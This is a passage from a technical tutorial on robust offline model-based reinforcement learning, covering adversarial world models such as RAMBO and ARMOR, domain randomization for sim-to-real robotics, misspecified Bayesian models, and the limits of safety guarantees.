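Ensemble disagreement can miss errors that the networks share, so another approach trains the model against the policy instead of estimating where the model is wrong. The model learns to predict the lowest return for the current policy that the data allow, and the policy learns to achieve a high return under that model. This single changing model replaces the whole uncertainty set, which exact robust planning searches state by state.

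The idea comes from robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. Their agent practices in a simulator against a learned opponent that applies disturbing forces. Training alternates between small updates to the agent that raise its return and small updates to the opponent that lower it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) poses a similar game for recorded data, with an opponent that sees the agent's action before choosing its own. This requires data that includes an opponent's moves, which ordinary logs lack. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) avoids this problem by making the world model the opponent.

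### Fitting the data while lowering the value

RAMBO-RL, or RAMBO for short, works as follows:

1. Fit seven neural networks to the data by maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible. Keep the five that best predict data held back from training.
2. Simulate short runs of two or five steps, starting from recorded states.
3. Update the policy and its value estimates, using recorded and simulated steps in equal parts.
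4. Update the five networks so that they still fit the data but give the current policy a lower value.
5. Return to step 2.

Each pass makes 1,000 small updates to the policy and 1,000 to the networks, and a full run takes 2,000 passes. Step 4 minimizes

λ · V(π) − average of ln P̂(s′, r | s, a) over the recorded transitions

where V(π) is the policy's value in the model and λ is the weight on lowering it. To find out how V(π) depends on the networks' weights, the algorithm draws outcomes from the model and averages

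[ r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) ] · ∇ ln P̂(s′, r | s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, so the bracketed term is positive when an outcome is better than expected. A step against this gradient makes such outcomes less probable and worse-than-expected ones more probable.

Suppose the current policy always drives the delivery robot fast, the robot broke down on 5 percent of its recorded fast trips, and λ is 0.0003. (Rigter and colleagues generally used the same λ, but on rescaled values.) If fast trips make up half of the data, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 6.3 percent chance of a breakdown. If they make up 1 percent of the data, the loss is lowest at 38 percent. If the robot has never driven fast, no data counteracts the adversarial training, and the predicted chance goes to 100 percent.

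Rigter and colleagues show the same effect in a small test. Actions could range from −1 to 1, but the data covered only −0.3 to 0.3. An ordinary planner exploited the fitted model by choosing an action near 1. With RAMBO, the model learned to predict bad results outside the recorded range, and the policy settled on about 0.3, the best recorded action.

### A data limit that holds only on average

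In the robot example, the adversary's freedom depends on the share of fast trips in the data rather than their number. If 1 percent of a million trips are fast, those 10,000 trips are enough to estimate their chance of a breakdown to within about half a percentage point. The adversary still sets it to 38 percent, because the other 990,000 trips dilute the evidence from the fast ones.

RAMBO's formal uncertainty set has the same weakness. It contains every model for which

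average over the data of (total variation distance from the fitted model)² ≤ ξ

With ξ = 0.0025, a model may be off by 0.05 on all of the data, or by 0.5 on 1 percent of it and exact on the rest. Its error outside the data is not limited.

The limit must therefore shrink as data accumulate. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit for problems with finitely many states that falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recorded transitions. Its version for continuous states assumes many samples of every recorded state and action, which robot data rarely contain. RAMBO replaces the explicit limit with a fixed λ, so it doesn't ensure that the model stays inside any particular set.

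### What gradient descent gives up

Rigter and colleagues take their guarantees from Uehara and Sun, who analyzed the exact problem. If the true world is one of the models the learner can represent, then with high probability the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value, and the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The bound on the gap in value between the two policies grows in proportion to √C, where C is at most the largest ratio of how often the other policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. The bound is about 4.5 times as large when C is 20 as when C is 1.

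The bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. If rewards are at most 1, no policy can have a value above 100, so the bound is uninformative until the rest of the expression falls below 0.01. Chen and colleagues state that two lemmas in Uehara and Sun's analysis of a related algorithm are wrong. They prove their own bound, but halving it takes about sixteen times as much data.

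These results assume that the adversary has found the exact worst case, but gradient descent may miss it. Suppose a network predicts that a robot will stop 1 meter short of a staircase, with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters, and that the goal lies beyond the stairs. A fall is ten standard deviations away, so the model's samples practically never include one. In the samples it does produce, stopping nearer the goal has a higher value, so the adversary's update, which lowers value, shifts the prediction backward, away from the fall. The algorithm's reported value is then higher than the true worst case and is no longer a lower bound. The policy and the adversary also rely on the same value estimates, so an error in those estimates distorts the training of both.

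The two players may also circle the solution without reaching it. In the example of the agent at its base, let q be the probability that the policy takes the first action and p the probability that this action leads to the good place. The chance of reaching the good place is

½ + 2(q − ½)(p − ½)

and the solution is q = p = ½. If p is above ½, the policy update raises q. Once q is above ½, the model update lowers p until it drops below ½, which makes q fall, and so on. The average of the policies along the way can be close to a fair coin while the last policy is far from it. A term that ties p to data dampens the cycle, but where there are no data there is no such term.

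In RAMBO's own tests with the adversary switched on, the value estimates diverged in three of 36 combinations of dataset and setting. Some runs without an adversary were also very unstable, so adversarial training can't be the only cause of the instability.

Chen and colleagues argue that alternating updates ignore the order of play. Their algorithm, ROMBRL, treats the policy as a leader and the model as a follower, so each policy update accounts for how the worst-case model would change in response. It also adjusts λ during training to enforce the data limit. On one walking-robot dataset, anticipating only the model's response helped slightly, and anticipating the change in λ as well helped much more. This comparison measured returns, so it doesn't show whether alternating updates had been cycling. The method's convergence theorem covers only starting points near a local solution and requires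 the model to learn much faster than the policy.

### Never worse than a reference policy

A designer often has a policy already in use and wants to be sure that a new one won't be worse. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build this aim into the game. Their method, ARMOR, looks for the policy that attains

max over π of [ min over P in U of ( R(π, P) − R(π_ref, P) ) ]

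where π_ref is the reference policy and U contains the models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. The reference policy scores exactly 0 in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case score is at least 0. If the true world is in U, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good there as the reference. The proof works even if the data contain nothing that the reference policy would do.

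In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, but the data contain only moves to the left, while the reference policy always goes right. A planner that maximizes the worst-case return goes left, since the right side might give no reward. ARMOR goes right, because in some models that fit the data the reference policy gets a high return there, and ARMOR can avoid doing worse than that policy only by imitating it.

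For the same reason, ARMOR can keep a dangerous policy. In the earlier table, Action A was worth 5 in all three models and Action B was worth 9, 8 and −20. If B is the reference, A's scores relative to B are −4, −3 and 25. ARMOR keeps B because A's worst score is −4, while B always scores 0 against itself. If the reference is to do nothing, ARMOR picks A.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove more generally that ARMOR can't improve on a reference policy that is optimal in at least one model in U. No policy can beat the reference in that model, so no policy can have a worst-case score above 0. The nominal model is normally in U, so if the reference came from an ordinary planner that exploited the nominal model's errors, ARMOR's objective doesn't favor any other policy over it. They accept that the reference defines the goal of learning and has to be chosen deliberately.

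ARMOR's formal set limits the *total* loss of fit over all the data, so 10,000 fast trips count as 10,000 pieces of evidence however many other trips there are. The practical algorithm instead uses averages over small batches with fixed weights. It gives the adversary a learning rate a thousand times the policy's, which should help it keep up. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee would still fail if the adversary were too weak.

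Experiments tested the guarantee on 14 datasets, using a reference policy that imitated an expert and often took actions missing from the data. ARMOR was clearly better than the reference on five datasets. On the other nine, it was counted as no worse because the confidence intervals overlapped, but they could also overlap if ARMOR were slightly worse.

### Benchmark scores and a little noise

On twelve D4RL datasets for simulated robots, RAMBO averaged 69 on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Without its adversary, it averaged 58. *MOReL*'s method averaged 64 and *MOPO*'s averaged 34. On six maze datasets, RAMBO averaged 11, while the best method without a world model averaged 63.

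These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they are weak evidence that the adversary counters model error. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings per dataset in the simulator and reported the best. On 8 of the 18 datasets, the best setting had the adversary switched off. RAMBO also learns values from short simulated runs, so the edge-of-reach problem could explain some of its gains. ARMOR simulates whole episodes, which should make it less vulnerable to that problem. It averaged 88 on nine of the datasets, compared with 84 for RAMBO and 88 for ATAC, which has no world model.

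Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the world differs slightly from the data. They added random noise to each transition, with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the change in state, and averaged the scores over nine datasets.

| Method | Approach | Score without noise | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | Adversarial world model | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| RAMBO | Adversarial world model | 82.7 | 66.0 |
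| MOBILE | World model without an adversary | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| COMBO | World model without an adversary | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| RORL | No world model, trained for robustness | 89.5 | 78.7 |
| CQL | No world model | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| EDAC | No world model | 93.0 | 68.3 |

RAMBO lost a fifth of its score, more than most of the methods without an adversary, so training against an adversarial model doesn't by itself make a policy robust. ROMBRL lost none of its score, though its best radius depends on the size of the disturbance, which a designer may not know in advance.

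ROMBRL also had the lowest average error in tracking its targets when controlling a simulated tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. A set of neural networks trained on operating data stood in for the real reactor.

These scores are average returns, so they don't measure safety directly. A robot's fall counts only as lost reward, and a policy with rare disasters can still score well.

### Latent models trained on perturbed data

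Adversarial training means something different in Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They fine-tune DINO-WM by minimizing

average over the data of [ max over small δ, δ′ of ‖f(z + δ, a + δ′) − z′‖² ]

where f is the model, z and z′ are the recorded image features before and after action a, and δ and δ′ are changes to the features and the action. The inner step looks for the changes that most increase the prediction error, whether they make the outcome look better or worse. The resulting model is therefore not pessimistic, and its predictions give no lower bound on a plan's value.

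Adversarial training makes the model's predictions change more smoothly as the actions change. This helps a planner that improves its actions by following the model's gradient, because the planner can otherwise get stuck at a false optimum. Agrawal and colleagues measured exploitation directly, as the difference between a plan's true and predicted distance from the goal. This difference grew during ordinary gradient planning and was smaller after adversarial training. With replanning, success rose from 68 to 98 percent on PointMaze, from 80 to 96 percent on Wall and from 76 to 92 percent on PushT. The sampling planner CEM reached 92, 82 and 92 percent but took about ten times as long.

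Retraining the model on the true results of the planner's plans worked less well. It raised success on PointMaze to 88 percent but made no difference on Wall or PushT. In the driving study described earlier, similar retraining sharply reduced red-light violations, so its usefulness seems to depend on the planner and the task.

Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap for CEM, but they measured it on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues also found no harm from a longer search. Tian and colleagues did find harm on Wall. Agrawal and colleagues tested the adversarial training for task success and prediction gaps, not for accidents, and haven't yet run it on a physical robot.

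### Steering a simulator toward bad runs

A diffusion model can generate a whole run at once by gradually removing noise from random numbers. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) nudges each step of this process toward runs with low returns and trains the policy on the resulting runs. The agent also keeps collecting real experience, unlike in RAMBO and ARMOR.

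Their objective is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs, known as the conditional value at risk. This equals the lowest average return that an adversary can cause if it can multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 10 percent. But a disaster with zero probability under the model stays impossible, however small α is. The algorithm only approximates this adversary, because it uses a learned estimate of each run's return to decide which way to steer.

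Foffano and colleagues trained policies for five simulated robots and then changed properties such as mass, friction and gravity. Their method usually had a higher average return than the alternatives, including the same kind of diffusion model without an adversary. It also had the highest or joint-highest return on four of the five robots under the original physics, so the added robustness seemed to reduce performance there very little. Under extreme changes, its performance fell on some tasks. They suggest that the adversary generates only runs that are plausible under the physics it was trained on, so the policy gets little training on very different physics.

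## Training across many randomized simulators

A designer who has a physics simulator can change the physics directly, without a learned adversary. In domain randomization, the training program starts every episode by drawing new values for simulator settings such as friction, mass, motor delay, lighting and camera position. A policy that works only at one exact friction value fails in most episodes, so training favors policies that work across the whole range.

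Each draw of simulator settings is one world model, and the ranges the settings are drawn from define a set of models. A single friction value usually applies to the whole floor for the whole episode, which links the states in a way that makes exact robust planning hard. Domain randomization handles these links easily because it only has to run the simulators, not find the worst one, but it doesn't normally provide a worst-case guarantee.

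### An average over simulators

The standard objective is

max over π of [ average of R(π, P) over simulators P drawn from the ranges ]

This is the Bayesian weighted average, with the sampling distribution in place of the posterior. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) instead maximizes the average over the worst fraction ε of cases. Setting ε to 1 gives the standard objective, and moving ε toward 0 approaches worst-case planning.

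Suppose a delivery robot trains in three equally common simulators, one with a dry floor, one with a wet floor and one with an icy floor. If ε is two-thirds, a policy's score is the average of its values in the two simulators where it does worst.

| Policy | Dry | Wet | Icy | Average | Worst two-thirds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12 | 9 | −6 | 5.0 | 1.5 | −6 |
| Moderate | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1 |
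| Careful | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2 |

The average favors fast driving, the worst two-thirds favors moderate driving, and the worst case favors careful driving.

An average gives little weight to rare simulators. If ice appeared in one episode in a hundred, the average for fast driving would rise to 10.3. Combinations of extreme settings are rarer still. If a program draws ten settings independently, all ten fall in the worst tenth of their ranges once in ten billion episodes, so during training the policy would almost certainly never encounter a disaster that requires all ten.

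In each round of training, EPOpt draws 240 simulators and runs the policy once in each. With ε = 0.1, it updates the policy using only the 24 runs with the lowest returns. Using only the worst runs from the start made learning unstable, so the first half of training used every run. The table shows results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, over a grid of test settings.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
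|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with the likeliest settings | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Many simulators, all runs | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Many simulators, worst half | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Many simulators, worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Many simulators, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Varying the simulator produced most of the gain in the mean. Training on the worst 10 percent then lowered the mean by 5 percent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Compared with that, training on the worst 5 percent lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile and barely changed the 5th percentile, so the extra pessimism had little benefit.

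### From noisy sensors to a Rubik's cube

The idea is older than modern deep learning. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) used simulated evolution to design controllers for a small two-wheeled robot, with no noise, realistic noise or twice the realistic noise in the simulator, and scored how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulation. Realistic noise gave the closest match on both tasks. For avoiding obstacles, it averaged 8.0 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for no noise and 6.8 for double noise. For seeking light, it averaged 7.8, compared with 5.6 for no noise and 5.4 for double noise.

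In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed that a very inaccurate simulator can still produce controllers that work on real robots if its designer varies the right things. Controllers developed in two crude simulators did so, including one that steered toward a triangle rather than a square.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to vision by training a network to locate objects in simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, lights, camera positions and clutter. On real images its average error was about 1.5 centimeters, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. When they left clutter out of training, the error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters.

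At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of ranges. Their method, automatic domain randomization, works as follows for the hand's controller:

1. Start with one simulator calibrated to the real hand, so that every range has zero width.
2. Pick one setting, fix it at the top or bottom of its range, and draw the others at random.
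3. Run the policy and record its score.
4. After enough scores for that end of the range, move the end outward if their average is above an upper threshold, or inward if it is below a lower one.

Training continues throughout on simulators drawn from the current ranges. The policy therefore faces harder conditions only after it has mastered easier ones.

The researchers tested each policy on the real hand ten times. A fully scrambled cube takes 43 steps, each of which turns a face or flips the whole cube.

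| Choice of ranges | Training | Mean steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic | Two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, wider | Months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, widest | Months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, widest, cameras only | Months | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In every row but the last, the cube had built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. The policies with the widest ranges also had much more training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of width.

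A simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, gives a fairer comparison. After equal training, the policy with hand-picked ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulation but only 2.7 on the robot. The policy with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the robot. The simulated test used the hand-picked ranges, so a high score there was a poor predictor of performance on the real hand.

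### Robot results from 2026

Recent studies confirm that randomization helps, but they differ on which settings matter most. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested robot control models that take camera images and written instructions. On real robots, varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying other settings, and varying everything together worked best. In *VLK* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot, lighting mattered far more than the camera.

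*AffordSim* (2026) measured how often a real robot put a banana on a plate, and *ARSTAG* (2026) measured how often a simulated one grasped a screw. The table compares training on every kind of variation with training that leaves one out. The simulated tests still included the variation left out of training.

| Study | Tested on | Left out of training | Success with everything | Success without it |
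|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AffordSim* | Real robot | Object position | 50% | 10% |
| *AffordSim* | Real robot | Background | 50% | 30% |
| *AffordSim* | Real robot | Lighting | 50% | 40% |
| *VLK* | Simulator | Lighting | 90% | 48% |
| *VLK* | Simulator | Camera position | 90% | 87% |
| *ARSTAG* | Simulator | Background | 77.5% | 0% |
| *ARSTAG* | Simulator | Table size and robot height | 77.5% | 70% |
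| *ARSTAG* | Simulator | Control delays and errors | 77.5% | 72.5% |

Each *AffordSim* figure for a model called Pi 0.5 comes from ten trials, so the difference for lighting is a single trial. Physical settings can matter more than visual ones when the task depends on contact. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), simulated success fell below 70 percent without variation in the soil or the obstacles, and to about 80 percent without variation in the camera.

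Randomization can also be a poor substitute for realism. *RoboRender* (2026) trained policies on photorealistic generated video and reached 71 percent success on real robots. Policies trained in ordinary simulation reached about 10 percent, and adding visual randomization raised this only to about 20 percent. On tasks that involved opening things, only the policies trained on photorealistic video ever succeeded.

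### Working out which simulator this is

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) study when the policy with the best average performance across simulators will also do well in the real world. They assume that one of M equally likely simulators matches the real world exactly. They define a policy's gap in a simulator as how far it falls short of the best policy for that simulator.

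Suppose some reference policy has a gap of at most C in every simulator. The policy with the best average has an average gap no larger than the reference policy's, so its M gaps add up to at most MC. None of them can be negative, which gives

gap in the real world ≤ M · C

The factor M comes from averaging over the simulators. With 100 simulators and a C of 5, the average gap is at most 5, but the policy could have a gap of 500 in one simulator and none in the others, and that simulator might be the one that matches the real world.

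To keep C small, the reference policy needs memory. For example, the delivery robot could brake briefly at the start to test the floor, then drive fast unless it finds ice. If the test lowers the reward by 1, this policy earns 11, 8 and 1 on the three floors. Its average of 6.7 is higher than that of any policy in the earlier table. A worst-case planner would still drive carefully without testing, because that guarantees 2 instead of 1.

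Chen and colleagues prove that the gap over H steps grows no faster than √H, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the loss per step therefore shrinks as the run gets longer, as it does for robust bandits. If every pair of simulators differs clearly somewhere, the gap grows only with a power of log H. A policy without memory can keep losing the same amount at every step because it never adapts to the simulator it is in.

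Akkaya and colleagues found that the Rubik's cube policy's memory stored information about the simulator. From this memory, a small network predicted whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average with more than 80 percent accuracy. For the cube's mass, which probably mattered less for the task, accuracy was only 50 to 60 percent. The policy's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a run, flips slowed down and then sped up again.

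The theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a bounded average time. Without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to H, so the bound doesn't apply to a robot that could break down permanently while testing the floor.

### When the ranges are too wide

For settings that vary continuously, the theory replaces M with one divided by the share of simulators close to the real world. Doubling the ranges of ten independent settings divides that share by 1,024 and multiplies the bound by 1,024.

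Ranges that are too wide can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose the designer adds a fourth, oil-covered floor that the robot will never encounter. On it, fast driving earns −30, moderate driving −10 and careful driving 1. The averages over all four floors are now −3.75, 1 and 2.25, so the standard objective favors careful driving, which averages only 2.7 on the three realistic floors. The policy that tests the floor first would still score highest, with an average of 5. This may be one reason very wide ranges worked for the Rubik's cube, where the policy could adapt as it went.

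*ARSTAG* measured how unneeded variation in training affects success. When the test background was fixed, a policy trained with varied backgrounds succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for one trained without them. Leaving out unneeded variation in table size and robot height gave the same improvement. In *AffordSim*, a banana's position varied within 10 centimeters on the real table. Widening the training range from 10 to 20 centimeters raised success from 30 to 50 percent, but widening it to 30 centimeters lowered success to 40 percent. The wider ranges also came with more training examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

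Wide randomization ranges are also harder to learn from. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on fixed ranges, training took longer the wider the range, and always longer than with ranges that grew during training.

Automatic widening sets the ranges by what the policy can handle, while other methods use real data. According to the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), SimOpt adjusts the distribution of settings until simulated runs resemble real ones, while BayRn adjusts it to improve the policy's return on the real robot. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a version that fits the distribution to recorded data before training. It notes that the bound for uniform sampling grows as N³ log N for N simulators, so going from 10 to 100 simulators raises it about 2,000-fold. Fitting can concentrate training on plausible simulators, but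 only on those the simulation program can produce.

### Errors that every simulator shares

Randomization varies only the settings that a simulator has. In the simulator for OpenAI's earlier work with the hand, two linked finger joints moved by roughly equal amounts, whereas in the real hand the part of the finger nearer the palm bends first. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys and recalibrated the model, rather than relying on wider ranges to cover the error, and found that performance improved significantly.

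Noise can also hide a shared error. Meeden found in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* that some real sensors err together, whereas simulators usually assume that each sensor's noise is independent. Averaging eight readings reduces independent noise to about 35 percent of its original size, but it doesn't reduce an error that all eight sensors share. Controllers transferred better when the simulator included these shared errors.

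Varying some settings can still give partial protection against errors in others. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with a fixed torso mass while varying friction, damping and inertia. The policy worked across a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass also varied in training. Akkaya and colleagues used random neural networks to disturb the simulated hand, hoping to cover effects that their simulator left out. The real hand still made some progress with a rubber glove on or with several fingers tied together, but they didn't measure how much these changes reduced its performance.

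The 1995 experiments include two cases of controllers exploiting a flaw present in every training run. In one, a controller in the noise-free simulator avoided obstacles by turning exactly 90 degrees each time and circling the room forever. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it left this path and hit objects on the side where its controller ignored the sensors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites these experiments as an early example of model exploitation.

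The other controller exploited excess noise. It was supposed to drive toward a lamp using one light sensor on each side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive it forward. The doubled noise in the simulator regularly pushed both readings over the threshold, so the simulated robot moved toward the lamp. Its behavior scored 7 out of 10. The real robot mostly jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. Its match with the simulation scored 2 out of 10, the lowest of all 30 controllers.

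## When the true world is outside the set

If all the simulators in a set share a flaw, the set leaves out the real world. In the earlier example with Actions A and B, A was worth 5 in all three models, so the worst-case planner chose A, with a guaranteed value of at least 5. Suppose the true world is a fourth one, in which A is worth −30. The planner still chooses A, because it considers only its three models, and the result is 35 below the guarantee. If doing nothing is still worth 0 in the fourth world, adding that world to the set would have made the planner do nothing.

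### How much the set can miss

The weaker form of coverage is enough, even if the set doesn't contain the fourth world. It requires at least one model to predict a value for the chosen policy π* no higher than its true value. If B is worth −15 in the fourth world, Model 3 covers B because it predicts −20, even if Model 3 is wrong about everything else. No model covers A, because none predicts a value below 5 for it.

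The planner is also drawn to such gaps, because an action whose main danger is missing from the set looks better than it should.

A small gap in the set does limited damage over a short horizon. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some model in U is within δ of the truth on the probability of any set of next states, for every state and action. The identity behind the reward penalties in *MOPO* then gives

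R(π*, P₀) ≥ v* − γδ/(1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the true value can fall short of the promised value by at most 0.9, out of a possible 10. With the same δ and γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, which makes it almost useless.

### The closest wrong hypothesis

Some planners use a posterior to choose the set, but no amount of data can raise the probability of a world whose prior probability is zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that the posterior instead concentrates near the hypotheses from which the truth has the lowest KL divergence. The result holds for independent observations, under conditions on the prior and the complexity of the hypotheses.

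This measure weights each outcome by how often it really happens, so a large error about a rare outcome may add little. Suppose a delivery robot has two hypotheses about its trips, both wrong.

| | On time | Late | Collision | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.700 | 0.299999 | 0.000001 | 0.006 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.022 |

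Hypothesis 1 is closer to the truth, although it understates the risk of a collision by a factor of 1,000. Over 1,000 trips, the ordinary arrivals typically multiply the odds in favor of Hypothesis 1 by about 7 billion. The robot will have about one collision in that time, which divides the odds by only 1,000.

If the hypotheses start out equally likely, a credible-set guardrail with α = 0.00005 will typically drop Hypothesis 2 after about 630 trips. From then on, it estimates the risk of a collision at one in a million.

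Bengio and colleagues point out that when the true theory is missing, their convergence result for independent data still holds for the theories closest to it. But a bound based on that version of the result would cover only the harm that the closest theory predicts, which here is a thousandth of the real risk.

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives a similar example with a normal model. With enough data, the posterior settles on the correct mean and standard deviation, whatever the true distribution's shape. The model then gives a probability of about two in a billion to a result at least six standard deviations from the mean. Other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can make such results 14 million times as likely. The paper calls this comparison "almost perversely extreme", because even a modest sample would expose such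 an odd distribution. A distribution that looks normal in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails would be much harder to detect.

More data can also narrow the posterior without making it right. *Variational bagging* (2025) notes that credible sets from a misspecified model generally can't be expected to have valid coverage. *Nonparametric Bayesian analysis of the compound Poisson prior for support boundary recovery* (2018) proves an extreme case where the hypotheses are step functions and the truth is a sloping line. As data accumulate, the credible interval for the line's average height shrinks, and the chance that it contains the true average falls to zero.

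If an agent's actions affect what it observes, they also affect which hypothesis counts as closest to the true world. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that beliefs concentrate on the models that are closest given the mix of actions the agent has taken so far. A robot that has mostly driven carefully will therefore favor a model that describes careful trips well, even if the model is badly wrong about fast ones.

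Demski and Garrabrant note in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent believes it lands heads either 40 or 60 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 60 percent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or tails is typical, which puts the odds above 10¹⁷ to 1 for one of the two hypotheses. The agent is then practically certain of a false hypothesis, and later tosses will eventually make it just as certain of the other.

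### Why some worlds will be missing

Limited computation is one reason to expect gaps in the set, since the real world is far larger than any computer in it. *Embedded Agency* adds that a planner might have the right physics and starting conditions and still work out the consequences only roughly. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the observations under each hypothesis. If the planner can't calculate this for the true hypothesis, it can't tell how much weight to give that hypothesis.

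The planner is also part of the world it models, so a complete model would have to include the planner and therefore the model itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping where a road will go when its builders will read the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else. Every map would be wrong, even one drawn by someone who understood the builders perfectly.

Other agents can have the same effect as those builders. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match, and otherwise Bob wins. If each could predict the other exactly, Alice would copy Bob's choice and Bob would do the opposite of Alice's, but no pair of choices fits both rules. So at least one of them must be wrong about the other, however powerful their computers are.

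Both players can make themselves unpredictable by tossing their coins, but this doesn't explain how players who start out ignorant would learn to predict each other correctly. The economists Kalai and Lehrer posed the general question, now known as the grain-of-truth problem, in 1993. The problem is to find a large class of strategies such that, if a player has a prior over the class and chooses the best strategy for that prior, the chosen strategy is also in the class. Otherwise, two players who reason this way may each use a strategy that the other ruled out from the start.

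A small class of strategies can contain the best response to uncertainty about which of its members an opponent is using. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a chosen round, or until the other player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. A player who is unsure which round the opponent has chosen does best by choosing a round of their own, so the best response is also in the class.

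*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proposes a solution for larger classes. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use it. If a program queries the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, and then produces the other, any definite answer would be false. The oracle therefore answers at random, and the program produces each output half of the time.

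Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended this work. Their class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players with reasonable priors over the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as the rest of the world.

These results show that agents can model one another without contradiction, but the agents need unlimited computing power. Their strategies are only limit-computable, so a program can approximate them ever more closely but can't bound the remaining error. A planner that must act after a finite time therefore can't get a guarantee from the approximation. As of October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak still considered finding a general and natural class an open problem.

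### Who checks the set?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that these gaps make some safety arguments circular. It examines Bengio and colleagues' bounds on harm, which assume that the true theory has a nonzero prior probability. To verify that assumption in an open-ended setting, designers would have to show that some theory on their list correctly describes everything about the world that matters for harm. According to the paper, this amounts to solving the safety problem that the bound was supposed to address.

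The critique doesn't dispute the theorems, and it acknowledges that Bengio and colleagues state the assumption. It also says that the guarantee fails completely if the assumption does, with no weaker guarantee for a list that is almost right. That is true of those theorems but too strong for worst-case planning in general, because the earlier inequality limits the loss from a small gap. But to use that inequality, designers would need a trustworthy figure for the size of the gap, and the same question would arise about that figure.

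The damage from this circularity depends on the setting. An engineer can confirm the top speed of a robot's motor without knowing how the robot will choose its routes, and the result holds for any planner that uses the motor. Checking a world model can therefore be easier than checking a planner. Checking the model becomes harder when it has to cover everything a capable planner might do to people, markets or other software.

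### Making coverage easier to get

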